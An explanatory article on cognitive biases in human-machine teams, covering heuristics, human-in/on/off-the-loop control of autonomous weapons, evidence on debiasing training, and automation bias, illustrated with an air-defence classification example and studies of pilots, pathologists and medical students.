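# Human cognitive biases in human-machine teams and the control of autonomous systems

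## Human judgement, machine advice and degrees of control

Human-machine decision-making covers the judgements and choices people make while using or supervising automated systems. For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which software has marked suspicious areas, a pilot monitors an autopilot, a benefits officer weighs a computed risk score, and an air-defence operator decides whether a shape on a screen is an enemy aircraft. People in these jobs rely on habits of judgement that psychologists have studied closely since the early 1970s, and some of these habits lead to predictable errors. Researchers study how a machine's involvement affects these errors, how far training can remove them, and what designers, commanders and courts should do about those that remain.

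In this field, a human-machine team is one or more people and machines whose combined work produces a decision or an action. The word "team" does not imply that the machine shares anyone's goals or deserves trust. A clerk with a scoring program counts as a team, and so does a headquarters staff with a dozen linked systems.

### Heuristics and cognitive biases

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that reaches a judgement from little information or effort. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974), who did most to shape the modern study of heuristics, argued in *Judgment under Uncertainty* that people estimate uncertain things with a small number of these shortcuts, which are generally useful but sometimes lead to serious errors. In their opening example, people judge an object's distance partly by how sharply they see it. This rule has some merit because, within any one scene, distant objects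 look more blurred than near ones. But sharpness also depends on the air, so people tend to overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on very clear days.

That pattern of failure is a cognitive bias, a systematic, predictable departure of human judgement from a stated standard of correctness. For example, a driver who passes an overturned car will, for a while, rate traffic accidents as more likely than before, although the road is no more dangerous. Tversky and Kahneman called this shortcut availability: judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

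In this definition, "systematic" separates a bias from a slip. Random slips largely cancel out over many judgements, whereas a bias pushes judgements the same way whenever the same conditions return, so anyone who knows the conditions can predict the direction of the error. The "stated standard" is the basis for calling a judgement wrong. The standard for distance is a tape measure, and the standard for confidence is how often people turn out to be right. Tversky and Kahneman reviewed studies in which people gave a range that they felt 98% sure contained an unknown quantity, such as a stock index on a given day. The true value should have fallen outside the range 2% of the time, but in most of the studies it did so about 30% of the time.

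Carelessness and wishful thinking do not fully explain these errors. Several of them appeared even when experimenters rewarded correct answers, and experienced researchers also made them when they judged by intuition. According to the US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), most named biases describe how human decisions differ from rational ones but do not explain how people actually decide. A designer who knows the name of a bias can therefore expect a particular error without yet knowing how to prevent it.

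Many accounts of bias distinguish fast from slow thinking. In *Designing Human-AI Systems*, Sánchez Olszewski (2024) summarises the theory as dividing thought into type 1 processes, which are fast, automatic and non-conscious, and type 2 processes, which are slow, controlled and conscious. Recognising a friend's face is a type 1 process, and checking a restaurant bill is type 2. Researchers in the tradition of Tversky and Kahneman attribute heuristics and the resulting biases to fast thinking. The division is useful because it suggests that people who are tired or short of time skip the slow check on their quick impressions. However, it is a disputed simplification. Critics doubt that mental processes fall into two neat groups, since a practised skill such as driving can be partly automatic and partly deliberate, and slow reasoning can also produce systematic errors. The terms are safest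 as shorthand for how much checking a person does.

### Decision aids and autonomous systems

Machines play two roles in decisions. A decision aid gives a person advice, alerts or classifications and leaves the choice to that person. An autonomous system selects and carries out actions without a human deciding on each one. A navigation app that proposes a route is a decision aid, and a car that picks the route and drives it is an autonomous system.

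Military writers usually call decision aids "decision-support systems". *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the term for algorithms that suggest solutions which a human expert can accept or reject. Its main American example is the Maven Smart System, which combines computer vision with other data to help staff identify targets. With Maven, a US Army corps needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, US commanders reportedly used Maven to get information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. Such systems do not fire weapons, but they change how many decisions reach a person and how quickly, which affects how much slow checking that person can do.

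The US Department of Defense classes a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous system can engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The classification does not depend on how advanced the software is. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) points out that the Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters on its own in the early 1990s, and so arguably meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. A far more capable modern system that only recommends targets does not meet it.

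### In, on and off the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's position relative to the "loop", the repeating cycle in which a person or machine observes a situation, decides and acts.

A person *in the loop* approves each action before it happens. The machine may find the target, track it and propose an attack, but it does not attack until the person agrees. This arrangement roughly matches the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category.

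A person *on the loop* watches the system and can intervene to stop it, whereas a person in the loop must act before the system can proceed. Being on the loop suits tasks that happen too fast for human reactions. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), exempts some operator-supervised systems from its special senior review, including those that defend a base or a ship with people aboard against attacks too sudden or too numerous to handle one at a time.

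A person *off the loop* sets limits beforehand, such as an area, a period of time and a class of target, and takes no part in the individual actions. Under the same directive, a weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints that its commanders and operators intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask for further human input. People still make decisions, but they make them earlier and in general terms, before anyone knows which objects the system will meet.

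In practice, the same machine can fall on either side of these boundaries. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage a target, which puts that operator in the loop. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends on both its technical capacity to act alone and the choice to let it do so. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that officials and analysts often cite an American requirement for a human in the loop that does not exist. The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase with no agreed definition. In mid-2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

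All three labels describe a person's position relative to the system, not how well that person judges. An operator who approves every suggestion on the screen is in the loop, but may also show automation bias, which means following a machine's output, or relying on its silence, despite accessible evidence to the contrary. The labels also do not establish whether such approval amounts to meaningful human control, which is control strong enough that the system's actions reflect human reasons and that responsible people answer for them.

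### The aircraft example

In a simple example, an operator at an air-defence screen must classify each approaching aircraft as friendly or hostile. A decision aid displays its own classification based on the sensor data. The operator can also check other evidence, such as the aircraft's speed, height and identification signal or the timetable of civil flights, and makes the final decision. Working alone, the operator would misclassify 20 of every 100 aircraft, and the aid would misclassify 10.

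The percentages are round figures for illustration, but researchers have studied the task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave it to about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by a few visible features, including the taper of the wing and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten timed rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to answer and parts of the aircraft hidden. In each timed round they classified the aircraft, usually received a recommendation from a source described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and then kept or changed their answer.

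Kahn and colleagues later ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the practice rounds, with clear images and no time limit, the cadets classified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public group 52%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the public group had barely learned the task, while the cadets came close to the imaginary operator's 80%. The experiment has no equivalent of the aid's 90% accuracy, because the researchers decided at random whether each recommendation would be right or wrong. That design is sensible for studying how people react to advice, but it cannot show how a team would perform with an aid of known, high accuracy.

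The example allows only two labels, so when the operator and the aid disagree, exactly one of them is right. The operator can then err by switching to the aid's wrong answer or by keeping their own wrong answer. The consequences also depend on the direction of the error. Labelling a friendly aircraft hostile may lead the defenders to shoot down one of their own aircraft or a civilian flight, while labelling a hostile aircraft friendly may let it get through and attack. An overall accuracy of 80% or 90% does not show how many errors are of each kind of mislabelling.

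People and machines can each contribute to a fatal misidentification. In 2003, two accidents involving the American Patriot air-defence missile killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began when the automated system misidentified aircraft, in organisations that usually favoured the automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

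The National Academies committee concluded from earlier experiments that people tend to start from the machine's recommendation and then gather evidence for or against it. The operator's judgement therefore depends on the aid's and is not a separate check on it. The operator's 80% applies to a person who has seen no advice, so it cannot be used to predict how often the operator would catch the aid's ten mistakes once the aid's label is on the screen. The quality of the final decision can depend on whether the person or the machine answers first, and on the form in which the advice appears.

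### Three responses to a biased operator

An organisation that runs such a screen and knows that its operators have biases can try to remove the bias from the person, remove the person from the decision, or design the joint decision around the bias.

Debiasing means trying to remove or weaken a bias in the person, usually by training or warning, without changing how the work is arranged. At the aircraft screen, it might mean teaching operators when the aid tends to fail and drilling them to look at the other evidence before they agree with it. Experts disagree about how much to expect from debiasing. The National Academies committee wrote in 2022 that little is known about how to overcome human biases. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' results as a sign that education can reduce some of the biases that arise with decision aids, but they add that their comparison cannot prove that training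 was the cause.

Removing the operator turns the aid into an autonomous system, with a person on the loop or off it. On the assumed figures, the screen would then classify 90 aircraft in 100 correctly, as long as the conditions in use resemble those in which its accuracy was measured. Such a system still depends on human judgement, because people select and label the data from which the software learns, choose the algorithm and set its operating limits. The National Academies committee cites a study that found that designers of machine-learning algorithms make at least ten significant subjective decisions, each of which could affect the quality of the result.

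The remaining option is accommodation, which means designing the machine, the task or the procedure so that the joint decision is good even though the bias remains. The screen might hide the aid's label until the operator has entered one, or present the evidence in a form that suits quick judgement. More ambitiously, software might predict a particular person's biases and adjust its advice accordingly, which the National Academies committee listed in 2022 as a subject for research. Designers need to know fairly precisely which bias is at work, because a measure that makes operators more sceptical of the aid's mistakes could also make them reject its correct answers.

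We can compare these options by measuring the team's accuracy against that of the operator alone and the aid alone. In the running example, a team that classifies 87 of 100 aircraft correctly does better than the operator but worse than the aid.

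## Whether a bias is inherent, and what training can change

A bias is inherent if it follows from how human cognition works and persists when a person knows about it. A tendency can meet one of these conditions without the other. Contact-lens wearers learn to suppress the reflex that shuts the eye when something touches it, while a foreign accent comes from ordinary learning and often survives decades of the speaker knowing about it. Training may therefore change a deeply rooted bias, and a failed training course does not prove that the bias comes from how human cognition works.

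### Two accounts of bias

Philosophers disagree about whether a bias has to be a fault. Part of the dispute concerns what people do under underdetermination, when the evidence fits several conclusions and something other than the evidence has to narrow them down. For example, a dot moving steadily across a radar screen might be an airliner, a friendly transport aircraft or a bomber whose pilot is imitating an airliner.

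On the functional account in Johnson's *Varieties of Bias* (2024), a bias is any assumption that does not come from the evidence and that cuts the possible conclusions down to a manageable number. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx explain in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) that such an assumption is neutral in itself and may be indispensable. Antony goes further in *The Importance of Being Partial* (2022), arguing that biases make human knowledge possible because the senses give people only limited access to the world.

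In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), Thomas Kelly argues that a bias involves a systematic departure from a genuine norm of morality, practical reason or sound belief. The usual definition of a cognitive bias fits this norm-theoretic account because it also measures judgement against a standard. Kelly distinguishes this sense of the word from a second one that implies no criticism, but Berker (2025) argues against the distinction in *Comments on Kelly*.

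The same behaviour can count as a bias on one account and not on the other. For example, an operator at an air-defence screen might treat any aircraft on a published civil route as civilian. This assumption goes beyond the evidence and narrows the possibilities, so it is a bias on the functional account. As long as only civilian aircraft use the route, the assumption causes no systematic error, so it is not a bias on Kelly's account. If hostile pilots start to use the route and the operator keeps the assumption, the operator will systematically mistake hostile aircraft for civilian ones, and the assumption is a bias on both accounts.

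Other cases fit only the norm-theoretic account. A benefits officer may see that two claims are identical in every relevant respect and still approve only the one from a neighbour. The officer has no gap in the evidence to fill. Kelly argues in a reply to Johnson, *In Defense of Bias*, that underdetermination is not the best way to understand many typical examples of bias.

What it means to call a bias inherent depends on how bias is defined. If a bias is any assumption that makes inference manageable, as Johnson defines it, everyone who reasons from limited evidence has some, and no training could remove them all. But no particular error has to be permanent. The operator can replace the assumption about civil routes with a better one and make fewer mistakes, while still being biased in Johnson's sense.

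### Why people keep using shortcuts

In the 1950s, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon gave an early explanation, called bounded rationality. Economists commonly modelled people as choosing the option with the highest expected value, which requires knowing every option, its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Simon objected that people lack the time, knowledge and memory for this. The National Academies committee summarises his view as that people are only approximately rational. A person with such limits often does best to stop searching once an option looks good enough. An operator with seven seconds per aircraft cannot compare each track with every flight plan, so they will use some shortcut, however well they understand the theory.

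Simon explained why people need shortcuts, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that these shortcuts are often very good. On this view, known as ecological rationality, a heuristic is rational to the extent that it suits the environment in which a person uses it. Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart* gives the example of catching a ball. A fielder can reach the place where the ball will land by running so that the ball seems to move in a straight line at constant speed. The fielder's path is often curved and looks inefficient, but the fielder never has to calculate the ball's trajectory.

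Statistics offers a more exact reason why a biased rule can beat an unbiased one. When someone uses a rule to estimate a quantity from a sample of data, the average size of the error has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Here bias has a narrower, statistical meaning. It is the gap between the true value and the rule's average estimate over many samples. Variance is how much the estimates differ from one sample to the next. Noise is randomness in the quantity being estimated, which no rule can predict.

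This example omits noise, which is the same for every rule. A simple rule with a bias of 2 and a variance of 1 has an expected squared error of 2² + 1 = 5. A more elaborate rule with no bias but a variance of 9 has an expected squared error of 0 + 9 = 9. The elaborate rule is right on average, but its estimates vary so much with chance differences between samples that single estimates land far from the truth. The simple rule's advantage depends on how much data there is. Variance is usually inversely proportional to sample size, whereas the bias of a rule that ignores relevant information stays the same. With twice the data, both rules have an expected squared error of 4.5. With three times the data, the error is 3 for the elaborate rule and about 4.3 for the simple rule.

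Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein ran a contest of this kind with real data from 20 environments, including school dropout rates and the fertility of fish. They compared several simple heuristics with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all available cues together. One heuristic, Take the Best, uses cues one at a time, starting with the most reliable. To judge which of two schools has more dropouts, it compares their attendance rates and picks the school with the lower one. It moves to the next cue only if the rates are equal. Take the Best won or did at least as well as regression, depending on the set-up, although it ignored much of the data.

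Czerlinski and colleagues tested rules that a computer applied the same way every time, but people are less consistent. Behavioral Scientist describes a study in which nine radiologists judged the same stomach ulcers on separate occasions and contradicted themselves about 20% of the time. Such inconsistency adds variance. If a person applying the simple rule above adds 5 points of variance, the score rises from 5 to 10, and the rule loses its advantage over the elaborate one. This may help explain why experts so rarely beat formulas. Across 136 comparisons in medicine and psychiatry, an algorithm did better than the experts in 63, tied with them in 65, and did worse in 8. Many of the successful algorithms in this literature were hardly more complicated than Take the Best. However, most such comparisons took place in stable conditions, so they do not show how people would compare with algorithms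 when conditions change quickly.

A shortcut that suits one setting can do harm in another. Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, reject a proposal to build human-like heuristics into algorithms. They point out that a doctor who ignores how common a disease is may reach a wrong diagnosis and order needless, harmful treatment.

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths go further with an account called resource rationality, which treats a way of thinking as rational if it makes the best use of limited time and effort. They have applied it to anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay too close to whatever number a person started from. In their model, a person begins at the anchor and improves the estimate in small steps. Early steps remove more error than later ones, so a sensible person stops when another step would improve the estimate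 too little to justify the time and effort.

A simplified calculation shows how anchoring can bias an estimate even when people use their effort well. Suppose the true answer is 100, the anchor is 20, and each step halves the remaining error. Four steps would move the estimate to 60, 80, 90 and 95, removing 40, 20, 10 and 5 units of error. If a person loses one point for each unit of remaining error and eight points for each step, the fourth step is not worth taking, and the person stops at 90. Someone who starts from 180 stops at 110 for the same reason. Their answers differ by 20 because their starting points were arbitrary. If time is short and each step deducts 15 points, they stop at 80 and 120.

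Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues tested this prediction in experiments that varied the penalties for time and error separately. People adjusted less from the anchor when the penalty for time was higher, and more when the penalty for error was higher. Some pull towards the anchor would then be inherent as long as thinking takes any time or effort, but its size would depend on penalties that an employer or a designer can change.

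Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, make the stronger claim that many biases come from the structure of the brain as a network of connected cells. They argue that such a network cannot delete information it has taken in, so an irrelevant number continues to influence later judgements. This group includes anchoring and hindsight bias, which makes past events seem more predictable than they were. They attribute other tendencies, such as copying the majority or preferring an immediate reward, to evolution in small groups of hunter-gatherers, and they expect people to suppress these more easily. The theory gives a reason to expect training to be difficult, but training studies are needed to measure how difficult it is.

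### What short training achieves

Knowing about a bias is not enough to avoid it, so researchers have turned to practice and feedback. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested two forms of training in *Debiasing Decisions*, a study funded by a research agency of the US intelligence services. They randomly assigned adults in Pittsburgh to watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game for about an hour. The video explained three biases and suggested ways to counter them. In the game, players made decisions as part of a detective story, then were shown how biased those decisions had been and given practice problems.

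The first experiment covered confirmation bias (seeking and interpreting evidence in ways that support what one already believes), the fundamental attribution error (explaining people's behaviour by their character and neglecting their circumstances) and the bias blind spot (believing oneself less biased than one's peers). The second covered anchoring, representativeness (judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case) and projection (assuming that others think and feel as one does).

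Immediately after the game, overall bias scores were 46% lower in the first experiment and 32% lower in the second. They were still 35% below their starting level two months after the first experiment, and 24% below three months after the second. The video reduced bias by 19% and 26% at first, and by 20% and 19% at the follow-up. In the first experiment, people who watched the video recognised the biases better afterwards, averaging 69 out of 100 against 59 for the players, but the players committed the biases less. Recognising a bias and avoiding it therefore seem to be partly separate skills.

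These figures probably overstate the benefit somewhat. The experiments had no untrained group, so the improvement includes any gain from having taken a similar test before. In a separate evaluation that Korteling and colleagues reviewed, people who had watched an unrelated video also became less biased over eight weeks, though by less than those who had played the games. The anchoring results are especially uncertain because answers to the questions meant to measure anchoring were not very consistent with one another. These results therefore cannot show whether anchoring is as hard to train away as Korteling and colleagues' theory implies.

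A test that resembles the training also cannot show what people will do at work, when nobody reminds them about bias. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether training carries over to such situations, using 290 graduate business students in Paris. The students played the detective game from the first experiment and, in an apparently unrelated class, solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Each student played the head of a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to race or withdraw. The possible winnings favoured racing, but at the temperature that day the engine was almost certain to fail. To see this, students had to compare two graphs with different scales, one of races with engine failures and one of races without.

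Among students who had not yet played the game, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of those who had. This is a relative reduction of 19%, although one version of the paper gives it as 29%. The trained students wrote down fewer arguments for racing, but not significantly more arguments against it. The effect was not significantly weaker among students who had trained six or seven weeks earlier.

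The students chose their own training dates, so the groups were not random, and better decision-makers may have signed up earlier. To check for this, Sellier and colleagues compared only students who played within three days before or after the case. The gap was larger, 48% against 73%, which makes a real effect likely. Even so, most of the trained students made the wrong decision.

Korteling and colleagues found few other studies of this quality. They screened 52 articles and kept the 12 that measured a bias at least two weeks after training. Eleven of these tested games or videos, many of them from the same US intelligence programme, and no follow-up lasted longer than 12 weeks. Only Sellier and colleagues measured transfer to real behaviour in a different setting. The reviewers concluded that there was too little evidence that training helps people decide better in real life. They were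 too harsh about the Paris result because they misread the 19% as the share of students who benefited, but this mistake doesn't change their conclusion that evidence is scarce.

A larger review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025), also reports modest gains. It found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. On average, teaching lowered the likelihood of committing a bias by 0.26 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student would do better than about 60% of untrained students. The reviewers judged every trial to have an unclear or high risk of distorted results, and they could not say whether the gains carried over beyond the classroom.

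Training against prejudice has a similar problem. It can raise awareness and change what people report about their own beliefs, but it does not consistently make their decisions fairer. CREST's *What reduces implicit bias in high stakes professional judgement* bases this conclusion on 38 studies from workplaces, courts, health care and education.

### From persistence to accommodation

Korteling and colleagues conclude from the weak evidence for training that organisations should improve the setting in which people decide. Their reasoning, in a fuller form than they give it, runs as follows:

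1. Some biases follow from how human cognition works, so they return whenever the same conditions return.
2. Warning and training do not remove these biases reliably under working conditions.
3. In some jobs, the errors that remain cause serious harm.
4. Changes to the machine, the task or the procedure can prevent much of this harm while the bias remains, at an acceptable cost.
5. Organisations in such jobs should therefore accommodate these biases and not rely on training people out of them.

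Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, tested whether training can reduce biases by comparing 113 university students in a semester-long critical thinking class with 284 students in other introductory philosophy classes. The class taught five rules, such as ignoring money one cannot recover and not inferring a cause from a correlation alone. Teachers introduced each rule with an easy case, so that students openly committed to it. For the rest of the semester, students met harder cases in which the rule applied less obviously, and teachers reminded them of their commitment when they broke the rule.

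The effects were several times larger than the average in the 2025 review. Before the course, students in both groups rated money already spent as a fairly strong reason to continue a project, at about 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. Afterwards the trained students' average was 1.4, while the others' had not changed. Sixteen months later, Bishop and colleagues used new questions to test the students who were still willing to take part. On four of the five rules, the trained students still did better than the others, by 0.83 to 1.06 standard deviations. On the fifth, which concerns the belief that a run of bad luck makes good luck more likely, both groups had done well from the start. The trained students also still accepted most of the sound arguments that the researchers had included to check whether they had simply learned to doubt everything.

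This result rules out the broad claim that training cannot produce a large and lasting change in a common bias, but it does not show how operators would behave at a screen. Students chose their own classes, and only 94 of the 397 took the last test, 28 of them from the trained group. One of the researchers had taught the course, and all the tests used the same format. The course also dealt with one type of bias, in which a person uses a poor rule although a better one is available. Bishop and colleagues distinguish this type from biases that arise from associations, such as stereotypes, and from biases that resemble optical illusions. A student who recognises a question about wasted money can apply the better rule, but an operator who has just seen a machine's label has no comparable rule for cancelling its influence and only a few seconds to look for one.

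Training can make some biased decisions less frequent, but many still occur, and nobody has shown that it works reliably for fast decisions made with a machine's advice. The better results of the West Point cadets are consistent with this. A moderate improvement may be well worth an hour's game for a business student, but may still leave an air-defence crew making too many errors.

An organisation has the same reason to redesign a task whether a persistent bias comes from the structure of the brain or from habit. Redesign also makes sense under resource rationality, which holds that biases are not fixed. If people stop checking when another check would take too much time or effort, a display that makes the next check quicker should reduce the error.

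Weak evidence for training does not support the claim that redesign works. Korteling and colleagues recommend checklists and an exercise in which a team imagines that its project has failed and asks why. They also suggest that computerised decision support may ultimately be the most effective remedy. But their review did not compare any of these with training, and decision aids can cause their own errors, including automation bias. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, written by some members of the 2025 review team, draws a different lesson from modest results. It describes biases as standard features of the brain and concludes that schools need to teach against them with more practice and feedback.

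There is separate evidence that changing how information is presented can help. Morewedge and colleagues cite research on fuel economy, which American drivers measure in miles per gallon (mpg). Replacing a 34-mpg car with a 50-mpg one sounds like a bigger saving than replacing a 16-mpg car with a 20-mpg one, but over 100 miles the first change saves about 0.9 gallons and the second saves 1.25. People judge such savings better when they see the same information as gallons per 100 miles, even without being taught about the bias.

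A redesign of this kind usually helps with only one type of decision, whereas people can apply a skill to other types as well. Morewedge and colleagues therefore recommend training alongside better incentives and clearer information. The argument for accommodation is compatible with this combination. It supports only the narrower rule that an organisation should not depend on training alone where errors seriously harm other people. In the racing case, a single graph of every race, with and without engine failures, would have shown the effect of cold weather to all the students, including the 59% of trained students who chose to race. Sellier and colleagues did not test such a graph, and its designer would have to show, as trainers must, that it still worked months later and outside the classroom.

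## Automation bias: relying on a machine too much

A decision aid can prevent some human errors and introduce others. Automation bias can cause errors of commission, in which a person acts on a machine's wrong output despite accessible evidence that contradicts it. For example, an air-defence operator might fire at an airliner because the screen labels it hostile, even though the aircraft is sending a civilian identification signal. Automation bias can also cause errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine has given no warning. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a pilot who relies on the autopilot and does not correct a drift in altitude that the altimeter shows.

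The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues produced errors of commission in a flight simulator in 1992. Pilots faced an engine fire, and an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Other instruments contradicted this advice, but 75% of the pilots followed it. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% shut down the wrong engine. Since some pilots made this mistake without a machine's advice, the difference of 50 percentage points is a better measure of the automated checklist's effect than the 75%. The experiment tested only wrong advice, so it does not show whether such checklists help or harm pilots overall.

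Whether a mistake counts as automation bias depends on what evidence the person could use. Jovchevski and colleagues treat evidence as accessible if someone with the expertise the job requires could, with their best mental effort, recognise that it contradicts the machine. Evidence is not accessible if the workload or screen design makes it unreasonably hard to reach. An analyst with only a few seconds to approve each target, as some reportedly had with the Israeli military's Lavender system, may therefore make fatal errors that do not count as automation bias.

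### Saving effort or trusting too much

Automation bias may arise because people are saving effort. Mosier and colleagues proposed in 1998 that people use the machine's output as a heuristic, in place of "vigilant information seeking and processing". Accepting a label takes almost no effort compared with checking several instruments against each other. On this account, a person can follow the machine without believing that it is especially good. The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues supported this view in 2000, when they found only a weak relationship between people's belief that computers are superior and their errors of commission.

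Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in 2010 that the cause of automation bias is overtrust, trusting a system more than its reliability warrants. Overtrust can arise easily. In research by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, most participants initially expected an automated aid to do far better than a human assistant. The researchers told participants that the aid had made twice as many errors as they had, yet participants trusted it more when they heard an explanation of why it might make errors. An honest explanation of a system's weaknesses can therefore increase people's reliance on it.

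The two explanations suggest different remedies. If people are saving effort, making contrary evidence quicker to check should help. If they trust the machine too much, they need a more accurate idea of how often and where it fails. Skitka and colleagues' results suggest that the right remedy depends on the task. In an earlier experiment, participants had all the relevant information within easy reach, and belief in the computer's superiority strongly predicted whether they followed advice that contradicted this information. Skitka and colleagues argued that such beliefs matter much less when people must work to find the evidence.

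Parasuraman and Manzey found that the bias tends to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports analysis. Workload and time pressure also affect it. Researchers long attributed the bias to divided attention, since pilots and control-room staff do several things at once, but a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera also found it among people with a single task, such as looking for cancer on a scan or interpreting a heart trace. Relieving operators of other duties may help, but it will not remove the problem.

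### Evidence unchecked and evidence overruled

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without checking accessible evidence that contradicts it, while in the strong form, the person has attended to this evidence and follows the machine anyway. The weak form can do just as much harm. The effort-saving account explains the weak form well but the strong form less easily, since the person has already done the work of checking, whereas overtrust can explain both.

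Lyell and colleagues (2017) found what looks like weak automation bias among 120 final-year medical students who prescribed drugs in a simulated electronic system. In the simpler scenarios, compared with no advice, incorrect advice increased errors of omission (missing a prescribing mistake that the software had failed to flag) by 33.3% and errors of commission (acting on a false alert) by 65.8%. Students made errors of commission partly because they looked at less of the information they could have used to check the advice.

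Rosbach and colleagues (2025) report the clearest candidate for strong automation bias. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without help from an AI system. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI help, the experts adopted a recommendation that contradicted their own independent assessment. The change improved accuracy in 29 cases and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one in the other 38. Time pressure did not make these harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors considerably larger.

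Those 38 cases put the rate of automation bias at 7% of all 560 estimates. Wrong advice misled the experts at a higher rate than this, because the 560 estimates include those for which the AI system's advice was right. If, for example, the advice had been wrong in 140 cases, the experts would have given up a correct assessment in 27% of them.

Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) tested whether the source of advice matters in a game where players decide whether to cooperate with a stranger. Each player first saw the stranger's earlier choices and judged how likely the stranger was to cooperate. In the fourth of six rounds, some players then received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. Among players who had judged the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% of those without advice chose to cooperate, compared with 44% of those who received AI advice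 to cooperate. The same advice attributed to an expert had no significant effect.

Jovchevski and colleagues regard this as strong support for their distinction, since players followed advice that contradicted both the record and their own assessment of it. The experiment shows that an AI label can outweigh a person's own judgement. It is less clear whether the players were wrong to give it so much weight, since they knew only a few of the stranger's past choices and some may have assumed the AI system had better information.

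It is also hard to tell what people do with contrary evidence once they have looked at it. Parasuraman and Manzey noted that little research shows whether people who make errors of commission give the machine's output too much weight or fail to take in the other evidence. An operator may look at an altitude reading without registering what it means. Eye-tracking equipment would record this as a check, even though the reading did not affect the operator's judgement.

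### When it is rational to defer

Following a machine seems sensible if it is usually better than the person. The pathologists may have lacked confidence in their own estimates and reasonably relied on a system that had worked well for them. Rosbach and colleagues did not control for confidence, so their experiment cannot rule this out.

The example of the air-defence screen shows how far this objection goes. Alone, the operator labels 80 of 100 aircraft correctly and the aid labels 90 correctly. Suppose the operator chooses a label before seeing the aid's, and that their errors are independent of each other. They will disagree about 26 aircraft on average:

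aid right, operator wrong: 100 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 18

operator right, aid wrong: 100 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 8

An operator who has no information beyond the aid's label should accept it every time, because overriding it in all 26 cases would correct 8 errors and introduce 18.

Suppose the operator can also check each aircraft's identification signal. The signal supports the operator's label in 6 of the 8 cases in which the operator is right, but in only 2 of the 18 in which the aid is right. Overriding the aid only when the signal supports the operator would correct 6 errors and introduce 2, so the team would label 94 aircraft correctly instead of 90.

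An operator who never checks the signal shows weak automation bias, and one who sees that the signal contradicts the aid but still follows the aid shows strong automation bias. Both will be right about 90 aircraft in 100, which is better than they could do alone, but will make avoidable errors. The aid's good record is a reason to follow it unless stronger evidence about a particular aircraft contradicts it. Skipping the check can still be reasonable if it takes too long. In this example, 26 checks prevent four errors. That is well worth the time when an error may destroy an airliner, but perhaps not when it misfiles an email.

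Jovchevski and colleagues reply to the objection with the case of a loan officer who judges a small-business applicant creditworthy, but without much confidence. An AI system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data include too few people who, like this applicant, have irregular income from gig work, but defers because the system has usually been accurate. Low confidence does not excuse this decision, because the officer has a specific reason to think that the system's record does not apply to this applicant. Jovchevski and colleagues add that we can call the decision biased if it proves incorrect, but the outcome of one loan cannot show whether it was biased, because both sensible and biased deference can turn out well or badly.

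The same caution applies to the pathologists' results. They changed their assessments for the worse 38 times and for the better 29 times, but a coin tossed 67 times would give a split at least this uneven about one time in three. The result shows that experts sometimes abandon correct judgements for a machine's wrong ones, but not that they would have done better to ignore the machine.

Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational, particularly when a system is much more accurate than people and its users cannot check its output in a reasonable time. They also distinguish automation bias from deferring to a machine to protect oneself. In a Canadian survey, many judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment software was very reliable but preferred to use it because it reduced the professional risk of their decisions. They did not trust it too much, so correcting their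 view of its accuracy would not change their behaviour.

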